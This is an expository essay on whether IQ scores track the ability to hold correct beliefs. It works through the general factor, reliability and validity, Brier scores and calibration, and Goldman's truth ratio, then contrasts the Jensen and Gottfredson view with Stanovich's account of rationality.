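# IQ tests and the ability to reach correct beliefs

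## What intelligence tests measure and what it means to reach correct beliefs

An intelligence test is a standard set of short mental problems that psychologists use to compare people. The resulting IQ score predicts school marks, job performance and many other outcomes to some degree, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about why. Some think the tests measure a general ability to get things right, which helps as much with a tax form or a rumour as with a puzzle. Others doubt that skill with puzzles carries over that far. People often confuse doing well on the tests with having beliefs that match the facts, and settling the question requires comparing the two. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with mental measurement, has tools for studying test performance, while epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has tools for saying what makes a set of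 beliefs good.

### The tests and their scores

Most IQ tests are batteries of several shorter tests, and matrices, number series and vocabulary are among the common ones.

In a matrix item, the test-taker sees a grid of three rows and three columns with figures in eight of the nine cells, and picks the ninth figure from a list of options. Suppose every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, and the figures have one stripe in the left column, two in the middle and three on the right. If the bottom row begins with a square and a circle, the missing figure is a triangle with three stripes. The test-taker has to work out, without being told, that shape and number of stripes determine the answer.

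A number series works in much the same way. The next number after 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 is 33, because the gaps between the numbers double each time. A mathematician could devise a rule that continues the series with 40, but the scorer would still mark 40 wrong. In a vocabulary item, the test-taker might have to pick the word closest in meaning to "candid" from "frank", "sweet", "secret" and "brief", and reasoning doesn't help someone who has never met the word. Psychologists use the term fluid intelligence for reasoning with unfamiliar material, as in the matrix and the series, and crystallized intelligence for acquired knowledge and skills, as in the vocabulary item.

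A raw count of correct answers means little without other people's results for comparison. Test publishers therefore give the test to a large sample of the population, rank the results within each age group, and convert the ranks to scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. A person who scores 115 is ahead of roughly 84% of the population. The name "intelligence quotient" comes from an older method, in which psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120.

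Modern IQ scores are ranks converted to numbers. They have no true zero, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. A score also doesn't show what share of questions about the world someone would get right. If everyone's reasoning improved by the same amount, publishers would recalculate their norms and the average would be 100 again.

### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman argued that mental tests of different kinds have something in common. His evidence was a pattern of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together: 0 means that a person's standing on one gives no hint of their standing on the other, and 1 means that it fixes it exactly. Suppose a psychologist gives three tests to a thousand people and finds these correlations:

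| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. People who do well on matrices tend to know more words, though the two tasks look nothing alike. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, explains such a table by supposing that each test correlates with one unobserved quantity, and that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with that quantity. The correlations here fit exactly if the quantity correlates 0.7 with matrices, 0.8 with number series and 0.6 with vocabulary: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Psychometricians call this quantity the general factor, or *g*. The average of the three squared figures is about 0.5, so the general factor accounts for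 about half of the differences between people on these tests. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

Fitting a single factor to three tests proves very little, because three adjustable numbers can nearly always match three correlations. Ten tests yield 45 correlations, which a single factor with only ten adjustable numbers can easily fail to reproduce. Psychologists usually find that large batteries also need narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, which they place beneath the general factor.

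The positive correlations appear across almost all kinds of tasks. Clearer Thinking, a non-profit that makes online reasoning tools and sells a cognitive assessment, collected results from 3,691 people on 62 tasks. It deliberately included tasks beyond the usual IQ material, such as riddles, games, reaction-time tests and following instructions. Nearly every task correlated positively with nearly every other, and one weighted average of the task scores accounted for about 45% of the variation, in line with the 40 to 50% that psychometricians usually report. The tasks did not cover navigating the natural world, complex movement such as dancing, or making art.

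An IQ score estimates a person's standing on the general factor. Two people with the same score can still differ a good deal, one stronger with numbers and the other with words. The factor summarizes correlations among scores on different mental tests, but it does not show whether a single mental resource or several overlapping processes produce them.

### Reliability, validity and how to read a correlation

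A person who takes two versions of the same test will usually get slightly different scores. Psychometricians treat an observed score as the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the person, and an error, which comes from things like lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep and the particular questions on the test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects the stable part. With a reliability of 0.9, the error has a standard deviation of almost 5 IQ points, and the same person's scores on two sittings would differ by 5 points or more nearly half the time.

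A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, just as bathroom scales can show the same wrong weight every morning. Researchers therefore also check a test's predictive validity, which is the correlation between its scores and a later outcome it is meant to predict, called the criterion. For a school test the criterion might be exam marks two years later, and for a hiring test a supervisor's ratings. Criteria contain measurement error too, which limits how high the correlation can go. If the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the supervisor's ratings only 0.5, a correlation that would be perfect without measurement error would appear as 0.67. Researchers often adjust validity figures upward for this reason, but they disagree about how large the adjustment should be.

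Most of the evidence on IQ consists of correlations, which are easy to misread. The table below translates three of them, assuming that both the score and the outcome follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the higher scorer of two random people also does better on the outcome | Chance that a person with IQ 130 does better than a person with IQ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
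| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | 92% |

Variance explained is the square of the correlation. It is the share of the variation in the outcome that is associated with variation in the score, and "explained" does not imply causation. The third column is calculated as ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. A correlation of 0.2 is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people but nearly useless for judging any one of them. Even at 0.5, the lower scorer comes out ahead in one pair out of three.

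Clearer Thinking found a correlation of 0.15 between IQ and self-reported household income, which means that the higher scorer of two random people would report the higher income about 55% of the time. The correlation between IQ and self-reported job performance was 0.18 overall, but it was 0.48 among people who scored 92 or below and close to zero in the middle and upper groups. This finding deserves caution because the low-scoring group had only 175 members and people were rating their own work, but it illustrates how a single correlation for a whole range of scores may not fit any part of that range particularly well.

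### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and coherence

Epistemic performance is how well a person's beliefs match the facts on the questions they face. Most beliefs come with some degree of confidence, so a good measure has to account for that confidence and not only count correct beliefs. Forecasting researchers commonly use the Brier score, which began as a way of checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

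Suppose three people give the probability of rain on each of four days:

| Day | Rain? | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wednesday | No | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thursday | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Clara called three days out of four correctly but did no better than Ben, who said 50 percent every time, because she was completely certain on the day she was wrong and received the maximum penalty. Some studies add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Scores then run from 0 to 2, and Anna gets 0.15 and Ben gets 0.5. A score of 0.25 can therefore mean guessing in one study and respectable forecasting in another, so a reader has to check which scale is in use.

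People can expect their best Brier score when they announce the probability they believe. If a person believes rain has probability *p* but announces *q*, the score they should expect is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on the announcement, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

A good score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about seventy of them. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. A person can have either skill without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and gets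 a Brier score of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Another forecaster, who says "60%" before every wet day and "40%" before every dry one, always tells the days apart but is much too timid, and gets 0.16. A listener who knew this habit could turn the timid forecasts into perfect ones, but nobody could use the first forecaster's answers to tell wet days from dry ones.

Measuring the accuracy of beliefs requires knowing what actually happened, but measuring their coherence, meaning their agreement with logic and the axioms of probability, does not. Someone who gives a 70% chance to rain and a 70% chance to no rain has made a mistake whatever the weather does. On the 0 to 2 Brier scale, where lower is better, those two numbers score 0.58 whether or not it rains, while a 50–50 forecast would have scored 0.5. Coherence prevents this kind of guaranteed loss but few other errors. For example,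 a person who is certain that the Earth is flat and certain that it is not round satisfies the axioms but is wrong.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call coherence and agreement with the facts the two gold standards of judgement. Where the facts are unavailable, as when a judge sets a sentence, they use two silver standards. One is consistency, which means giving similar answers to similar cases. They cite a 1998 experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for the same case were within ten percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than twenty points apart 13% of the time. The other silver standard is discrimination, which here means only that a person gives different answers to different cases, whether or not the answers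 are true.

According to Mellers and colleagues, most studies have found only a weak connection between reasoning coherently and being right. Forecasting is an exception. Several research teams gave people coherence problems before asking for predictions, then gave the coherent people's predictions more weight in the group average. This improved accuracy by more than 30% over a simple mean.

### Truth ratio and power

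The measures so far take the list of questions as given. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who judged ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to truth, saw that it also matters which questions interest people. Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, sets out Goldman's standards. Reliability is the ratio of truths to all the beliefs that a practice produces. Power is its ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them. Psychometricians use "reliability" differently, to mean the consistency of a measure, and a person who repeats the same false beliefs year after year is consistent. The share of a person's beliefs that are true is therefore more clearly called the "truth ratio", a phrase that Hatfield (1986) uses in discussing Goldman in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*.

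Suppose the same hundred questions matter to two neighbours. One forms an opinion only when the evidence is overwhelming. She answers 20 of the questions and gets 19 right, so her truth ratio is 95% and her power is 19 out of 100. The other answers 90 and gets about 72 right. His truth ratio is only 80%, but he has nearly four times as many true beliefs, along with about 18 false ones to her one. Which of them is doing better depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If a true belief earns one point, he comes out ahead unless a false one loses more than about three.

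Philosophers have long disagreed about how to trade power against truth ratio. *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (Fallis, 2008) notes that epistemologists, including Hume and Descartes, have typically treated error as the worst outcome. William James thought that power could sometimes outweigh truth ratio, since a rule so strict that it shut out some truths altogether would be irrational. Wikipedia may be slightly less accurate than *Britannica*, but it is several times larger, and Fallis concludes that people may well be better off with it. He thinks the right trade-off often depends on the circumstances, and that seems correct. For example, a pharmacist checking a dose needs a high truth ratio, while a detective with no suspects needs power.

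IQ tests reward getting answers right over avoiding wrong ones, though nobody has argued for this choice. A typical battery gives credit for correct answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones, so a sensible test-taker guesses whenever in doubt. The score resembles a measure of power, the ability to get many answers right, on a list of questions someone else chose. It doesn't measure whether the person knows when to have no opinion.

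### Test items and real questions

The designers of the matrix item at the start of this section worked hard to put everything the test-taker needs on the page and to ensure that only one answer, recorded in a scoring key, is correct. The total score may matter a great deal, but nobody cares whether the missing figure is a triangle or a square. Vocabulary items differ slightly because they require outside knowledge, but the test-taker still chooses from a short list that includes the correct answer.

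A sixty-year-old man whose surgeon proposes an operation for his painful knee, by comparison, first has to choose the question. He could ask whether the operation will help, but it may matter more whether it will help more than six months of exercise. Then he has to find evidence from the surgeon, a brother-in-law who had the same operation, and medical trials that he may not know how to look for. He must weigh these sources, including a surgeon who has seen hundreds of knees but also earns a living by operating on them. He also has to judge when to stop reading and decide. If a better trial contradicts his conclusion a year later, he ought to change his mind, though by then he may have had the operation and would much rather believe that it was a good idea. He may never find out whether he was right.

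Psychologists have built problems that are more open-ended than a matrix item but less so than the case of the man with the knee. In one that Mellers and colleagues used, the player intercepts a message in a cipher called Alpha, sent at low frequency, and has to work out whether the Red team or the Blue team sent it. The player may open two of four data logs, which show how often Red uses Alpha, how often Blue uses Alpha, and how often each team transmits at low frequency. The useful choice is a pair that covers the same feature for both teams. If Red uses Alpha for 80% of its messages and Blue uses it for 95%, Blue is slightly more likely to be the sender, assuming the teams send equally many messages. A player who saw only Red's figure might suspect Red. In an older version of the problem, people often chose two logs that could not be compared. In other problems of this kind, people order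 a medical test whose result could not change the treatment, which shows that they don't know when to stop gathering evidence. The cipher problem requires the solver to pick out evidence, as the man with the knee must and as a matrix item does not. But the solver still chooses from only four logs, and the experimenter knows which choices are good.

Hatfield objected to Goldman that many mental processes have no truth ratio of their own, because how often they produce true beliefs depends on what the person already believes. For example, fitting new information to existing beliefs leads a person towards truth if those beliefs are mostly true and away from it if they are mostly false, so much depends on the surrounding culture. The same may hold for whatever the general factor measures. Someone who thinks quickly but starts from bad premises and bad sources could reach false conclusions faster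 and defend them better. Hatfield's argument does not show that this is the usual result, since quick thinkers may also be better at noticing that a source is bad. But it does mean that nobody can tell from the design of the tests whether people who score higher reach more correct beliefs.

Some steps in answering a real question resemble test items. The man with the knee has to understand the leaflet, hold several facts in mind and see what follows from them, and hardly anyone denies that a higher IQ helps with that. It is less settled whether it also helps with choosing the question, searching for information, judging what to trust, deciding when to stop and revising the answer. The central question is whether people who score higher on intelligence tests also hold truer beliefs about the questions they face in life, how much truer, and whether the ability the tests measure causes the difference.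 A correlation near 0.7 would make an IQ score a fair stand-in for good judgement. If the correlation were 0.2, the person with the lower score would have the more accurate beliefs in 44 of every 100 pairs of people.

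## The view that test scores reflect a general ability to get things right

Samuel Johnson, the English critic and dictionary-maker, once heard a historian attribute the success of Caesar, Shakespeare and Newton to their very different gifts. Johnson disagreed. He thought that one man "has more mind than another" and can turn it to war, poetry or physics, just as a vigorous man can walk north as easily as south. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career defending the idea of general ability, retells the story in *The g Factor* (1998) as an early statement of that idea.

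If Johnson was right, people who do well on intelligence tests should also do well at finding out what is true. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike came close to defining intelligence this way at a symposium in 1921, where he described it as the power of "good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Thirteen other psychologists each gave a different definition, and Jensen thought most of the fourteen, including Thorndike's, too vague to be useful.

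The case for the view has five steps:

1. Every item on an intelligence test has a correct answer, so a high score means getting many things right.
2. People who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on very different kinds.
3. The tests therefore tap something that isn't tied to any particular content.
4. Daily life is full of problems with the same structure as test items.
5. Whatever produces right answers on the test therefore also produces correct beliefs outside it.

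### What counts as a good response

Jensen's definition of an ability fits the first step quite well. He requires that people can perform the act more reliably than luck would allow, which rules out holding a winning lottery ticket, and that observers can score it against an objective standard. Someone who repeats 7164835 after hearing it once may have heard their own telephone number, so they have to repeat several other strings before anyone can credit them with a memory for seven digits. Similarly, a person with good judgement should be right repeatedly and on different questions.

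However, Jensen's standard is proficiency, which is broader than truth. Reacting to a light in 400 milliseconds is more proficient than reacting in 450, and a figure skater can show ability if the judges agree on the marks, but neither performance involves a correct belief. Very simple tasks also correlate with the general factor. According to Jensen, a combined score from several tasks that require no reasoning can reflect the factor as strongly as a reasoning test does. So the tests can't all be rewarding true answers. They may all reward efficient handling of information, which usually helps people find true answers.

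### The indifference of the indicator

When the French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first practical intelligence test in 1905, he combined different kinds of tasks because the total score agreed with teachers' opinions and predicted school results. Many psychologists took the total to be an average of separate skills. Charles Spearman thought this explained nothing, because nobody had drawn a proper sample of skills to average.

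Spearman's own explanation, from 1927, was the "indifference of the indicator". Each task measures the general factor plus something specific to that task. The specific parts are unrelated, so they tend to cancel out in a long test, while the general part adds up. The content of the tasks hardly matters, and he thought that even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" would work if they correlated with the general factor as highly as other tests did.

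Tasks that each measure the general factor poorly can add up to a very good measure of it. Suppose that each task correlates *r* with the factor and that the tasks have nothing else in common. The total over *k* tasks then correlates with the factor at √(*kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)). If *r* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.71 for ten tasks and 0.95 for a hundred. Jensen makes a similar point about the Stanford-Binet test. Two people picked at random differ by about 18 points on average, but they would differ by only about 5 if the items didn't correlate with each other.

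Psychologists have tested Spearman's claim directly. Jensen describes a 1987 study in which Robert L. Thorndike, Edward's son, started with 65 varied tests from the US Air Force. He sorted 48 of them at random into six batteries of eight. He then added each of the remaining 17 tests to every battery in turn and calculated how strongly it correlated with that battery's general factor. The six sets of results agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85 between them, although no two batteries shared a test.

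Exceptions to the pattern of positive correlations are rare. Humphreys (1986) found that they involve tasks with hardly any mental content, such as how many very easy items a person attempts against the clock. Clearer Thinking's results on its 62 tasks agree with this. Factor analysis also doesn't always produce a general factor. Jensen points out that personality questionnaires have never yielded one.

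Most of the tests' predictive power also seems to come from this general factor. *The IQ Halo effect*, a web page that collects findings on intelligence, includes long passages from a 2004 review by the American personnel psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They describe four samples of US military trainees, totaling almost 138,000 people. A model in which only general ability influenced training results fitted the data well, while models in which specific aptitudes had their own influence did not.

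All this supports the claim that the tests measure something broad, but it need not be a single thing. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that the mind has a large pool of small elements and that each test draws on many of them. Complex tests draw on more elements, so they overlap more and correlate more highly. Jensen (1984), in *General Intelligence Factor*, lists this among several unproven explanations of the general factor. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, an article on Thomson's dispute with Spearman, Thomson accepted factor analysis as a description and doubted only the causal claims that people based on it. On his account, high scorers have an advantage in daily life to the extent that everyday problems draw on the same elements as the tests.

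### Vocabulary as a record of past inferences

Vocabulary tests correlate highly with the general factor, even when every other test in the battery is nonverbal. This is surprising because a vocabulary item seems to test only memory.

Jensen's explanation is that people learn most words by inferring their meaning from several contexts, rather than from definitions. For example, a girl reads that her friend's uncle was "taciturn" and that dinner passed in silence. The word might mean angry, shy or quiet. Later she reads about a taciturn but friendly shopkeeper, which makes "angry" unlikely. Then she reads about a taciturn man who speaks to large crowds without fear and goes home without another word, so she can drop "shy" as well. People with more general ability need fewer such encounters, so over many years they learn many more words from the same books and conversations. Jensen notes that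 even full siblings who grow up together differ a lot in vocabulary by adolescence, and that these differences correlate with differences on nonverbal tests. He explains the results of general-information tests in the same way.

Vocabulary scores are some of the best evidence for this view, because a word's meaning is a fact about the world that people usually learn outside of tests. A vocabulary score reflects thousands of small conclusions that a person reached correctly, mostly without noticing. But the argument depends on people having had similar exposure to words. A child who reads for two hours a day meets far more words than one who doesn't read, and Jensen applies his explanation only to people who have had similar opportunities to learn.

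The meanings of words are also unusually easy to get right. People mostly use words correctly, nobody gains by misleading a child about what "taciturn" means, and later examples correct wrong guesses. A person wondering whether a supplement works or whether a politician is lying has none of these advantages. Skill at drawing conclusions from plentiful, accurate evidence may carry over only partly to evidence that is scarce or slanted.

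### Timetables and medicine labels

In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson (2001) looks for the general factor in two tests of everyday reading whose designers had no interest in measuring intelligence. The Educational Testing Service gave the National Adult Literacy Survey to 26,091 American adults, who had to do things like find information in a bus schedule or use a calculator to work out the cost of carpeting a room. In the other test, 2,659 patients at two large city hospitals answered questions such as how many times a day to take a medicine, given the label on its bottle.

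The designers of the adult survey expected to find three separate skills, for prose, documents and quantities. The three scales correlated above 0.9 with each other, so they ranked people almost identically. The designers then studied what made some items harder than others, and on all three scales it was the complexity of the information people had to process. The reading difficulty of the text did not explain it. For example, finding the next bus on a timetable is easier than finding the last Saturday bus that still meets a train, though the words on the timetable are the same. Gottfredson concluded that the designers had sampled everyday tasks and ended up with something close to an intelligence test. *Why g matters* (Gottfredson, 1997) had already described the general factor as essentially the ability to deal with cognitive complexity.

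The hospital research also found that 62% of diabetic patients with the weakest health literacy did not know to eat some form of sugar if they suddenly became sweaty, nervous or shaky, which are signs of low blood sugar. The question was obviously important to them and had a definite answer, and most had presumably received instructions about it.

The evidence is less direct than Gottfredson's conclusion suggests. She knew of no study that had compared people's results on the adult survey with their IQ scores, so she inferred the connection from the pattern of survey results. The close agreement between the three scales shows that one ability runs through the literacy tasks, but that ability could depend a good deal on schooling. Health-literacy tests do correlate at 0.7 to 0.9 with each other and with established tests that strongly reflect the general factor. But patients who read poorly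 may also have been older, sicker or less educated, any of which could explain part of the gap in what they knew about their illness.

### Life as a long test

Even if general ability helps with timetables, its effect on any one occasion may be small. The sociologist Robert Gordon answered this point in 1997 by treating life as a battery of mental tests. Gottfredson, who builds on his work, argues that each item on an IQ test also depends mostly on things other than general ability, such as whether the test-taker happens to know a word. The general factor dominates the total because it has a small influence on every item, while the other influences vary from item to item. She suggests that the same may apply to decisions about money, health and work over many years.

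Spearman's algebra also applies to everyday problems. If general ability correlates only 0.1 with how well a person handles each problem, and everything else is chance, it correlates 0.71 with their total over a hundred problems and 0.95 with their total over a thousand.

Gottfredson's example is Project 100,000, under which the US military in the late 1960s accepted men whose test scores, equivalent to IQs of about 80 to 85, would normally have kept them out. In the project's early years 94.6% of them completed basic training, compared with 97.5% of a control group, and some analysts thought the project had gone well. But the gap widened at each later stage. After 18 months fewer than half of the low-scoring men were still serving, compared with 72.8% of the control group.

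Losses accumulated differently in this example, compounding because a man who failed at one stage was out. Some civilian mistakes, such as ignoring the signs of a heart attack, probably work the same way, but a person who misreads a bus timetable can try again the next day. The military also discharged men for reasons that had little to do with what they believed.

The algebra also has a weakness, because it treats everything except general ability as chance. Suppose a second trait, such as willingness to listen to unwelcome evidence, is unrelated to general ability and matters just as much on every problem. If each trait correlates 0.2 with success on a single problem, general ability correlates 0.67 with the total over a hundred problems. That figure can't go above 0.71 however many problems there are, because the second trait's effect adds up just as fast. Gottfredson maintains that nothing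 else influences so many activities so consistently, though she accepts that conscientiousness is useful in all kinds of work. The view depends in large part on whether any habit of thought has as consistent an influence as general ability.

### From supplied problems to chosen questions

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that everyday problems have the same structure as test items. Reading a timetable resembles a test, because the information is on the page and there is one right answer. But the man deciding about a knee operation has to choose the question, find the evidence and decide when to stop looking. Gottfredson concedes that people largely choose which of life's "subtests" to take, that they get unequal amounts of help, and that tasks that involve getting along with or influencing others depend less on general ability. Judging whether a surgeon is giving honest advice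 is partly such a task.

A defender could reply with Spearman's principle that all mental tasks draw on general ability, which would include choosing a question and weighing sources. This is probably true, but it leaves open how much these tasks draw on it. Spearman's claim covered tasks that correlate equally with the general factor, and in his own studies of schoolchildren the correlations ranged from 0.94 for matrices to 0.04 for speed at mazes. Someone has to measure where choosing good questions falls in that range.

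Evidence from work is a better reply to the objection that high scorers are good only at problems someone else has set out for them. Gottfredson analysed data on most American occupations around 1970 and found that they differed mainly in complexity. The more complex jobs involved more planning, advising and analysing, and gave people more freedom to direct themselves. If the objection were right, high scorers' advantage should shrink in these jobs, but it grows, and test scores predict performance best there. Still, an employer decides what the work is for, and clients and colleagues often notice mistakes. Few people get that kind of guidance or correction when they form opinions about religion or their own marriage.

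Gordon's argument also suggests why the advantage might be hard to see. People with different abilities take on different problems, and it is hard to say whether one person is a better electrician than another is a doctor. Someone who takes on harder questions could be wrong as often as a neighbour who asks only easy ones, even though the first person would do better on any list of questions given to both. This is a reasonable point, but it means that everyday success rates can't settle the matter either way, and that a fair comparison requires giving people the same questions.

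### A strong claim and a modest one

The stronger of the two conclusions this argument can support is that the general factor is the ability to reach correct beliefs, which is roughly what Thorndike's definition implies. If so, people with equal general ability and the same information should be equally good at getting things right. A habit such as ignoring evidence against one's own side would not make a person less accurate unless it also lowered their test score.

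Jensen rejects any such definition. He argues that the general factor is not reasoning, problem solving, or any other mental process, because a factor exists only in the differences between people. We can watch one person learn to throw darts, but we have to compare several people on several tasks to discover that some learn faster in general. Spearman was similarly cautious, and compared identifying the factor to betting on a card after seeing only its back. Gottfredson's "ability to deal with cognitive complexity" partly describes the factor, but dealing with complexity isn't the same as finding the truth, since a barrister can organise a very complicated case for a guilty client.

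The modest version of this view is that general ability is one substantial cause of having correct beliefs. It fits the public statement that 52 researchers signed after the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and class. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) quote the statement's definition of intelligence, which covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and does not mention truth. The signatories also said that virtually all activities require some reasoning and decision-making, but that a high IQ does not guarantee success.

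Even the modest claim needs evidence that general ability is a cause. Gottfredson recalls in *g Theory* that when she finished her doctorate in 1977, sociologists generally believed that test scores predict success only because they pass on the parents' social advantages. Comparisons of siblings are evidence against this view. Biological siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, compared with 17 for strangers, and siblings with different IQs differ in education, jobs and earnings almost as much as unrelated people with the same IQ gap. Differences between family homes therefore can't explain most of the effect. But the siblings may also have differed in diligence or health, and the studies measured careers and income, which are at best a rough guide to whether someone's beliefs are true.

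A direct test would give people of different abilities the same questions about the world and check their answers against the facts. A correlation of 0.3 between IQ and accuracy would be consistent with the modest claim, but the strong claim would require a correlation close to 1 after correcting for measurement error.

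## The view that tests measure mental capacity but not good thinking

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, expects the correlation between IQ and accuracy to be modest. He objects that people mistake the general factor for good thinking, even though someone can have plenty of mental capacity and use it badly or not at all. He doesn't dispute that the general factor exists or that the tests measure it well.

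In 2002 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics for research, much of it with Amos Tversky, on how people misjudge probabilities and make poor choices. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, find it curious that common IQ tests check for none of these errors, although most people think of IQ as the measure of good thinking. They think the usual criticism of the tests, that they leave out things like empathy, motivation and social skill, concedes too much because it implies that the tests at least cover thinking.

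### Two kinds of rationality

Stanovich uses the word "rationality" for what the tests leave out, and he distinguishes two kinds. Epistemic rationality is how well a person's beliefs match the world, which is close to epistemic performance. Instrumental rationality is acting so as to get what one most wants with the resources one has. The man with the bad knee needs both. He could still be limping a year later because he wrongly believed that an operation would cure the pain, however well he planned it, or because he knew that exercise would work better but never did any.

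Only epistemic rationality bears directly on whether people with high scores hold truer beliefs. Many of the failings on Stanovich's list are errors of choice, such as caring too much about short-term rewards, which people with accurate beliefs can still make.

In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) coined that term, modelled on "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. Educational psychologists traditionally identified a learning disability by a gap between a child's IQ and a particular skill, such as reading. Stanovich argued that a gap between IQ and reasoning would qualify just as well.

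Some people do have dysrationalia, but this is to be expected, because whenever two traits correlate imperfectly, some people will be high on one and low on the other. If skill at reasoning correlated 0.3 with IQ, about one in four people with an IQ of 130 would be below average at reasoning. If it correlated 0.7, only about one in forty would be. So the interesting question is how common dysrationalia is.

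### The three-part model

Many psychologists divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processing is fast and automatic, like recognising a face or reading a word. Type 2 processing is slow and deliberate, and it uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Stanovich splits Type 2 processing in two, which gives the three "minds" he explains in Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009).

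The autonomous mind is his name for all the Type 1 processes, including skills that have become automatic through practice. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold and manipulate information, which tests of fluid intelligence measure. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, such as how readily they question their first answer or how much evidence they collect before reaching a conclusion.

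The difference between the algorithmic and reflective minds is easiest to see in hypothetical reasoning. To work out what would follow if a rumour were false, a person has to keep the imagined situation separate from what they currently believe, which Stanovich calls decoupling. Decoupling takes effort, and people with more capacity can sustain it for longer and in more complicated situations. But they first have to think to ask whether the rumour is false. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, treat the ability to sustain decoupling as a capacity and the tendency to start it as a disposition.

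Even a person who starts reasoning about a problem and has the capacity to continue may not know what to do next. David Perkins, a psychologist at Harvard, coined the term "mindware" for the rules, facts and strategies that people retrieve from memory when they reason. Examples are the rules that a treatment should be compared with a control group and that the probability of a disease depends on how common it is. On this account, a rational answer requires capacity, the disposition to use it, and the right mindware. Stanovich says intelligence tests assess only capacity.

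Some psychologists criticize the model because they think a single kind of process can explain the findings behind the Type 1 and Type 2 distinction. Evans and Stanovich (2013) replied that experiments, studies of individual differences and neuroscience all support the distinction. A finding in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) is a bigger problem for the model. In problems where statistics pointed to one answer and a stereotype to another, people with high capacity were better at judging by the statistics, while people with low capacity were better at judging by the stereotype. A deadline did not change this pattern. This suggests that people with high capacity do better partly because their first answers are better, which would leave them with fewer mistakes to catch.

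### Doing one's best and doing what one usually does

Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest at a clearly defined task, from typical performance, which is what they do when nobody is pressing them. The two can be very different. Researchers found a very low correlation between the fastest speed that supermarket cashiers could reach and their usual speed.

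An IQ test measures maximal performance. The examiner asks people to do their best, the instructions make the problem clear, and everyone knows there is an answer and that finding it will take some thought. In ordinary life, nobody tells the man with the knee that the brother-in-law's story is a reasoning problem. He has to notice that himself, and he may do so less often than he could.

IQ items also rarely contain a tempting wrong answer. Stanovich and Toplak contrast them with the problems that Kahneman and others devised, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and people have to work out for themselves what kind of question they face. Someone who can define "control group" when asked may not think of one when a friend recommends a herbal tea. These problems aren't a pure measure of typical performance, because people answering them know that a psychologist is watching. Stanovich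 claims only that they come closer to measuring it than IQ tests do.

Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, illustrates the difference between mental capacity and good thinking with a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up able to hold one more item in working memory. Baron and Stanovich both doubt that much would change the next day. They expect that people would use the same useless remedies and make the same bad investments, but do so faster.

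This seems right about the next day, but less obviously so about the next twenty years. Jensen argued that people with more general ability learn more words from the same conversations, and the same could hold for learning which remedies work. The thought experiment shows that capacity is not mindware, but capacity could still affect how much mindware people pick up.

### Two problems and where people go wrong

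The best-known problem with a tempting wrong answer is about a bat and a ball. A shop charges $1.10 for the pair, and the price of the bat is exactly $1 above that of the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

Many people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard have given the wrong answer. The reason can't be that they lacked the capacity or the knowledge, because they could all have done the addition needed to check their answer, but didn't. A ten-year-old who answers "10 cents" might do so for a different reason, and we can't tell the reason from the wrong answer alone.

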